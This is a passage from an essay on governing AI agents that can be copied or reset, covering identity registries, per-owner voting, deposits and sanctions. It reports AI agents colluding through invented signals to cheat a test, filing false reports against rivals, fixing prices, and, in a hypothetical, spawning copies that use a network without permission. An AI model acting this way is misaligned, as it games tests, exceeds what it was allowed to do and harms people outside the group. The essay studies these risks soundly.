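The ban on cryptocurrency promotion probably had less effect than it seems. Promotional posts in the general community became fewer, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, so posts of all kinds must have fallen by about 80 per cent at the same time. By the end of the month, after Moltbook had changed other rules, the share had risen to 53 per cent. The limits on new agents are the most convincing case of a rule having an effect, although the average newcomer still made 3.6 posts on its first day, against a limit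 of three.

Even so, each agent downloads the checklist again at every heartbeat, so a new rule in it survives a reset, while a complaint from another agent may be lost.

### Who is doing the writing

All these studies treat the posts as the behaviour of agents, but some were not. In the first days, a security hole let people post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much of the activity was human. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. Ning Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average, and classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were classed as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as under human influence.

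The second figure is probably too high. Ning Li's data cover the forum's first two weeks, and on 5 February Moltbook told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. An agent that posted at every check for a week on each schedule would score about 1.2 and count as human-influenced even if no human had intervened. Zerhoudi's team also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts, many of which acted several times a minute, and took the irregularity as a sign of automatic scripts.

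Ning Li's best evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to log in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours, well above their usual share. This shows that their owners were paying attention, but not that they wrote the posts.

It's also unclear how many owners there were. Zerhoudi's team found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all of them to a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 98.8 per cent of those X accounts still had the default picture and the typical one had no followers, so one person could have set up many of them. Ning Li cites security researchers who found that some 17,000 people's accounts were behind 1.5 million registered agents. Ning Li also identified four accounts that had written 32 per cent of all comments, with their timing coordinated to within a second. If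 many of the agents that complained about tokens had the same owner, their complaints were not independent.

*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which describes the collection Manik and Wang used, presents Moltbook as populated only by agents and therefore free of the mixing with humans found elsewhere. At most, this is true of the account names. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) more cautiously notes that public posts can't show how far an agent acted on its own decisions rather than its user's prompts. A better statistical method would not settle the question, because Moltbook does not record whether an owner drafted or edited a post.

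### Unplanned events and unknown causes

Observing agents in use reveals events that no experimenter would have thought of or been able to arrange. For example, agents belonging to thousands of owners, who each wanted something different, published 356,389 token posts in a day. Agents have also made rules for themselves where they were not supposed to interact. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been running separately made contact with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that they developed shared signals such as HOLD and VETO while cooperating to cheat on a test, though their coordination sometimes gave way to conflict.

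The causes of agents' behaviour are harder to establish. If an agent stops posting tokens after a complaint, it may have read the complaint, its owner may have lost interest, or Moltbook may have changed the checklist. Experiments can separate such explanations by randomising what each agent sees. Vaid did this with examples of cheating, and *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found in a randomised test that one agent's admission of cheating could increase cheating by others, and that one honest agent could reduce it.

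Those results suggest that agents can respond to their peers, so agents on Moltbook may fail to respond because of how the forum delivers messages rather than because of the models. Moltbook could test this by showing complaints to a random half of the agents that provoked them, then clearing the memories of some of those agents.

### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia has managed bots for far longer than Moltbook has, and its human editors make the rules instead of expecting the bots to work out norms among themselves. On the English-language Wikipedia, anyone who wants to run a bot must first describe its task in a public request, which other editors can question. A group of experienced volunteers then decides whether to approve it, usually after a short trial. Approval covers only that task, and a substantially different one needs a new request.

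The bot works under its own account, whose page must name the human operator. The operator has to answer complaints and repair any damage. An administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or runs without approval.

These rules would work on a bot with no memory. A block stops the bot from editing and deters its operator, who remembers the block and will have to ask the same volunteers for the next approval. Restarting the bot or making twenty copies of it doesn't clear the operator's record.

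Most of these bots are simple programs, so their operators can say in advance what they will do. A volunteer would find it much harder to approve an AI agent's task from a description, because the agent's owner often can't predict what it will do.

Even a simple bot can upset people by enforcing a norm too consistently. Wikipedia's editors are expected to sign their comments on discussion pages, but in 2006 many forgot and a few preferred not to. An editor called Hagerman got approval for HagermanBot, which added the missing signatures. R. Stuart Geiger, a researcher who documented the dispute, describes how some editors objected because the bot allowed no exceptions to what they had understood as a flexible custom.

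The two sides settled the matter by argument. Hagerman let editors opt out, and bot developers later adopted a standard tag that people could put on a page to keep bots away. Hagerman had changed HagermanBot's code, so the settlement did not depend on the bot's memory.

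## Proposals for holding copied and reset agents to shared norms

Blocking a Wikipedia bot works because its operator remembers the block. Most proposals for AI agents similarly rely on someone or something outside the agent to preserve what a norm depends on, such as the memory of a past penalty. This is necessary if an agent can lose its memory or be copied fifty times overnight.

| What copying or resetting removes | Proposed substitute | Where the memory is kept |
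|---|---|---|
| A lasting name | An ID tied to a person or firm | A registry |
| One vote each | Votes counted per owner | A registry of owners |
| Something to lose | A deposit, forfeited on a breach | Whoever holds the money |
| Knowledge of what the group agreed | A shared file of rules | The file |
| Fear of punishment | Sanctions on the operator, or on a whole model version | The operator or developer |

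### Names that lead back to an owner

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. The ID would contain a unique identifier and could link to past incidents, safety information and the IDs of related instances. If a user saved an instance's history and reloaded it later, the instance would keep its ID. If the user started two branches from one history, each branch would get a new ID linked to the original.

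This would only partly solve the problem of the shop's refund agent. If the operator copied the agent together with its history, the links would show that all twenty agents had a common origin. But the operator could instead open nineteen new sessions and paste in the same instructions, and then there might be no links. *IDs for AI Systems* acknowledges that users could avoid links in this way. A full reset would also produce a new instance, with a new ID and a clean record.

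A link to the owner is therefore more useful than a number for each agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding. Someone checks the identity of a person or firm, then links it to an agent or to the agent's actions. An intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it only when somebody needs it for legal action. The link leads back to the same owner no matter how often the owner resets or copies the agent, much as Habitat's paid accounts led back to a customer.

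Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from a workshop that Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, helped host in August 2026. An agent would register with a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier that works like a car's number plate. Anyone dealing with the agent could ignore the identifier, check that it was genuine, or ask the registry for more information. Hadfield and her co-authors want the system to record how agents descend from one another and to work for agents whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

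They call the identifiers "pairwise", which normally means that each party dealing with an agent sees a different one. That would protect the owner's privacy, but two victims who compared identifiers couldn't tell that the same agent had cheated them both unless the registry helped.

Developers have already built parts of such systems. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) presents a working prototype that uses biometric checks to tie an agent to its operator and cryptographic proofs to show that nobody has swapped the agent's program. *AICID* (2026) describes an early registry of AI scientists in which each record names the model and the human operator. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that a national identity system in China hides the owner's identity from every business the agent deals with and reveals it only to a legally authorised body.

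Identity schemes could harm people who have done nothing wrong. A leak could expose an agent's owner, and the fear of exposure could discourage whistleblowers. Companies could track an agent's ID across services, as they track people with web cookies. Governments could force the company running the agent to name its user. Services might also rank users by risk and unfairly refuse some of them.

The schemes could also concentrate power. People who run agents on their own computers might struggle to get accepted IDs and have to use a large company's agents instead. Whoever ran the registry could shut an agent out of every service that required an ID. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, with services still open to agents without IDs.

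### One owner with sixty agents

Suppose one owner runs 60 agents in an online marketplace, and 50 other owners run one each. The first owner proposes a rule that buyers must pay before inspecting the goods, and all the other owners oppose it.

| Votes counted | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per agent | 60 | 50 | Passes with 54.5% |
| Per owner | 1 | 50 | Fails with 2.0% |

If each agent had a vote, a higher threshold would give little protection, because the large owner could meet even LambdaMOO's two-thirds requirement by starting 40 more agents.

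Counting per owner depends on identity binding, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* presents partly as a defence against Sybil attacks on systems such as online voting. The large owner could still win by persuading 50 other people to register as owners and vote for the rule. That is harder than starting 50 copies, but setting up 50 companies might not be. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that many American states let people form companies without disclosing who owns them.

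Voting per owner may also be unfair to the large owner, whose agents might do more than half of the marketplace's business. As a compromise, an owner's votes could grow more slowly than their number of agents. If votes equalled the square root of that number, the large owner would have about 7.7 votes and would still lose.

The marketplace could count complaints per owner as well, so that 60 copies making the same mistake about a supplier would count as one complainant. But if the supplier really had cheated all 60 agents on separate occasions, the marketplace would ignore 59 offences. It would do better to record both the number of incidents and the number of owners reporting them.

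### What a deposit changes

Suppose an agent in this marketplace makes £20 more by cheating a customer than by serving them honestly. If new accounts are free, the large owner can have all 60 agents cheat once, close their accounts and return under new names. This whitewashing earns the owner an extra £1,200, and the owner can repeat it the next day.

A deposit would make this less attractive. The marketplace could require £50 for each account, return it when the account closes, and keep it if somebody proves a breach. The gain would then depend on how often breaches are proved.

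| Chance of proving a breach | Expected loss of deposit, per account | Net gain per account | Net gain for 60 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £0 | £20 | £1,200 |
| 25% | £12.50 | £7.50 | £450 |
| 50% | £25 | −£5 | −£300 |
| 100% | £50 | −£30 | −£1,800 |

In general, the deposit has to be larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of proving it. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, estimates that chance for work that looks correct but has the wrong meaning. It puts the chance at 33 to 67 per cent when several agents do the same task and a language model compares the results, and at 70 to 90 per cent when a person checks the work. The deposit in the example would need to be about £61 if the chance were 33 per cent and £22 if it were 90 per cent. An automatic check that only confirms a file is unaltered would almost never catch this kind of cheating,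 so no deposit would be large enough.

Honest newcomers would lose less than under Friedman and Resnick's system of dues, because they would get their money back. At 5 per cent interest, a £50 deposit would cost them £2.50 a year. This low cost also makes deposits a poor defence against extra votes, since the large owner could keep a permanent majority under per-agent voting for £150 a year in lost interest.

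*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a harder case, in which an agent with a better reputation has more money within reach to steal. Its reputation also brings future business, which is a reason to stay honest. Suppose an agent could take half the money it handles, normally earns a 10 per cent fee and can restart for free. Suppose also that tying up a deposit costs 5 per cent of its value. Under the paper's formula, the agent gains more today by stealing if the deposit is less than about 42 per cent of the money handled. The prospect of future business might still keep it honest with a smaller deposit, but a deposit of about 42 per cent would be a heavy burden on an honest agent.

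Gatta and colleagues apply their model to ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents that trade using the Ethereum blockchain. The standard gives each agent a lasting identifier and a public record of feedback, but doesn't require a verified owner. The person behind an agent with a bad record can therefore abandon it and start another. Their results are theoretical, so they don't show how real agents would respond to losing a deposit.

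Other designs combine deposits with registration. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a registry with three levels, the highest of which requires a bond. In *BE-CTDE* (2026), a scheme for agents that learn together, flagged agents lose their deposits, and part of the money goes to unflagged agents. This payout would be dangerous in a marketplace where agents reported their rivals, because it would reward false accusations.

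### Rules that outlast every agent

The shop could keep its rules, such as asking for a photograph before approving a refund, in a shared file that every agent reads before starting work. Copying or resetting an agent would not change the file.

*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that groups of agents need explicit institutions that work independently of how each agent is built. It draws on two decades of earlier research on software agents, including ISLANDER, in which designers specify roles and rules, and AMELI, which checks agents' actions as they happen and applies sanctions. Since that research, Rehm's fishery and Emergence World have shown that language-model agents can write and vote on their own stored rules.

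A new agent can learn a rule from a file, but a norm also depends on whether others follow it. The shop could also record in the file how often agents had asked for photographs that month, and what happened when they didn't. A reset agent would then have some basis for the expectations that people form through experience.

The main risk is that one bad edit reaches every agent. An attacker who added "approve all refunds over £500" could mislead all twenty agents. The shop could limit who may edit the file and keep old versions, but then whoever could edit the file would control the rules.

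### Sanctions on the operator or the whole model

An operator keeps its memory and money when it resets an agent, so the operator is an obvious target for sanctions. It could also have prevented many breaches by changing the agent's instructions or limiting its tools. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that current technical protocols can show that somebody authorised an agent but not who is legally responsible for it. The review *AI Identity* (April 2026) reported that no jurisdiction had set up a liability framework for autonomous agents.

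Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies, which consult other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and the householder never knew what they were doing. Punishing the householder would do little to stop it happening again. Kolt (2026) similarly doubts that ordinary incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

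Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, owned by people and run by AI agents. It would hold property and could be sued, and a digital certificate would show which actions were the company's. A court could fine the company without working out which copy had made the decision. Agents that needed the company's money and computing power for their goals would have a reason to obey the law and to watch the agents they shared control with.

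This works only if the agents care about the company's future, and an agent whose only goal is to finish its current task may not. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that owners might use such companies to escape liability, and they note that existing law may already be enough. Nobody had tried an A-corp when they wrote in August 2026, but Argentina's Congress was considering a bill to allow them, and Delaware had introduced a similar proposal.

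Another option is to sanction every copy of a model at once. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would disclose how they trained and tested each model, and businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it. If a serious danger emerged, the government could suspend the registration, and businesses would have to stop using the model.

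Suspension suits faults that all copies share, and it works however often an operator resets them. But it would also take the refund agent away from a shop where it had done nothing wrong. It would be harder to enforce against people who had downloaded a model to their own computers. A developer might also whitewash on a much larger scale by making a small change and registering the result as a new model.

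### An experiment with agents that report each other

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when agents can have one another removed. Their agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots for users' approval, or fished from a shared lake. Each run lasted 15 rounds. The agents knew the norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Half were meant to behave well and half badly.

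Some of the bad agents had instructions to win at all costs, and some versions also suggested abusing the reporting system. Others ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. In the marketing and chatbot settings, these agents filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

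When the platform removed every reported agent in the marketing and chatbot settings, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as the specially trained bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt compared this method with four others across 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. They scored each method on how well it removed agents that had broken a norm while sparing those that hadn't, with a score of 1 meaning no better than chance.

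| What the platform does | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Removes every reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Has a small AI model check each report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Also removes the reporter if the check rejects the report | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Gives more weight to reporters with a good record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Does the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

The last method never had the highest peak, but it was the most reliable, coming first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. A reporter starts with a reputation of 2/3. After *v* accurate and *f* false reports, its reputation is (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 1.5*f*(*f* + 1)). One false report cuts a newcomer's reputation to 1/3. Returning to 2/3 takes six accurate reports after one false report and 18 after two.

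Agents in this experiment could see only their last five rounds, but this was not a problem because the platform kept their reputations throughout. The method assumes, however, that a removed agent stays out and that nobody can get a new name. If agents could get new names, one with a false report could regain as much standing by opening another account as by filing six accurate reports. The owner of 60 agents could file a false report from each, replace them all and start again. A single report from a new account can trigger a check, and in every check the small model might remove an innocent agent.

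Ye and Steinhardt leave the study of changing populations to future work. They measured which agents the platform removed but not whether the threat of removal made the others behave better. Removal is closer to prevention than to deterrence, and it would work on an agent with no memory as long as neither the agent nor its owner could return.

### Who should make the norms

All these methods need somebody to decide what counts as a breach. Designers could decide in advance by building limits into an agent's code or training. Such limits apply to every copy, survive every reset, and don't depend on an agent's neighbours behaving well. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents not to make cryptocurrency transactions without a person's permission. They think this would be easier than extending identity checks across the whole economy.

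Fixed rules work less well when the right action depends on circumstances. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay that develops Hadfield's ideas gives the example of an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A local official might urge the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. People on social media might accuse another supplier of not paying taxes, or a lower court might have found that supplier guilty. No designer could list every such case, and the relevant laws and customs may change after training.

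Hadfield proposes building institutions that agents can consult when they need to act. The essay starts from a theory by Hadfield and Barry Weingast, in which social order depends on members punishing the same things. To do that, members need a shared source of decisions about which acts deserve punishment, such as a court. Those decisions have to be clear, stable and impartial enough for members to expect others to follow them. The retailer's agent could look up whether the accusation of tax evasion had any official standing. If it did, the agent might be expected to help enforce the norm by refusing to do business with the supplier.

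This would suit agents that operators reset, because they could look up the current rule after each reset. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes agents with a component that works out which institution in their surroundings has authority. But an agent that can predict punishment can also look for harmful acts that nobody will punish. The theory also assumes that agents pursue their own interests, but Anchor in CoordX World kept following its instructions however often the police punished it.

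An advantage of local rule-making is that members know what their work requires. The warehouse staff knew why they needed photographs, while a national institution would have had no reason to consider that need. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that smaller groups can have their own standards within limits set by a wider one. For example, religious groups can shun members who dress immodestly but can't abuse children.

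Agents could settle many local questions among themselves, such as the format of an invoice. There is a stronger case for leaving other norms to the people they act for, who have to live with the results and can be held responsible for them. But owners are not impartial either. In the marketplace example, voting per owner protects the 50 small owners from the large one, but customers who own no agents get no vote, even though all 51 owners might agree to raise prices.

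A group of agents could agree to fix prices without asking anyone, and for them that agreement could be a good norm. Ye and Steinhardt cite research in which pricing agents competing for profit settled on prices high enough to harm consumers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns more generally that better cooperation among agents can harm people outside the group.

IDs, deposits and shared files would strengthen a norm against cutting prices. The group could identify an agent that cut its prices, keep its deposit and record the offence where every new copy would read it. A marketplace could reasonably let its members decide how quickly to answer messages, but outsiders have to impose the ban on price-fixing and check that members obey it.
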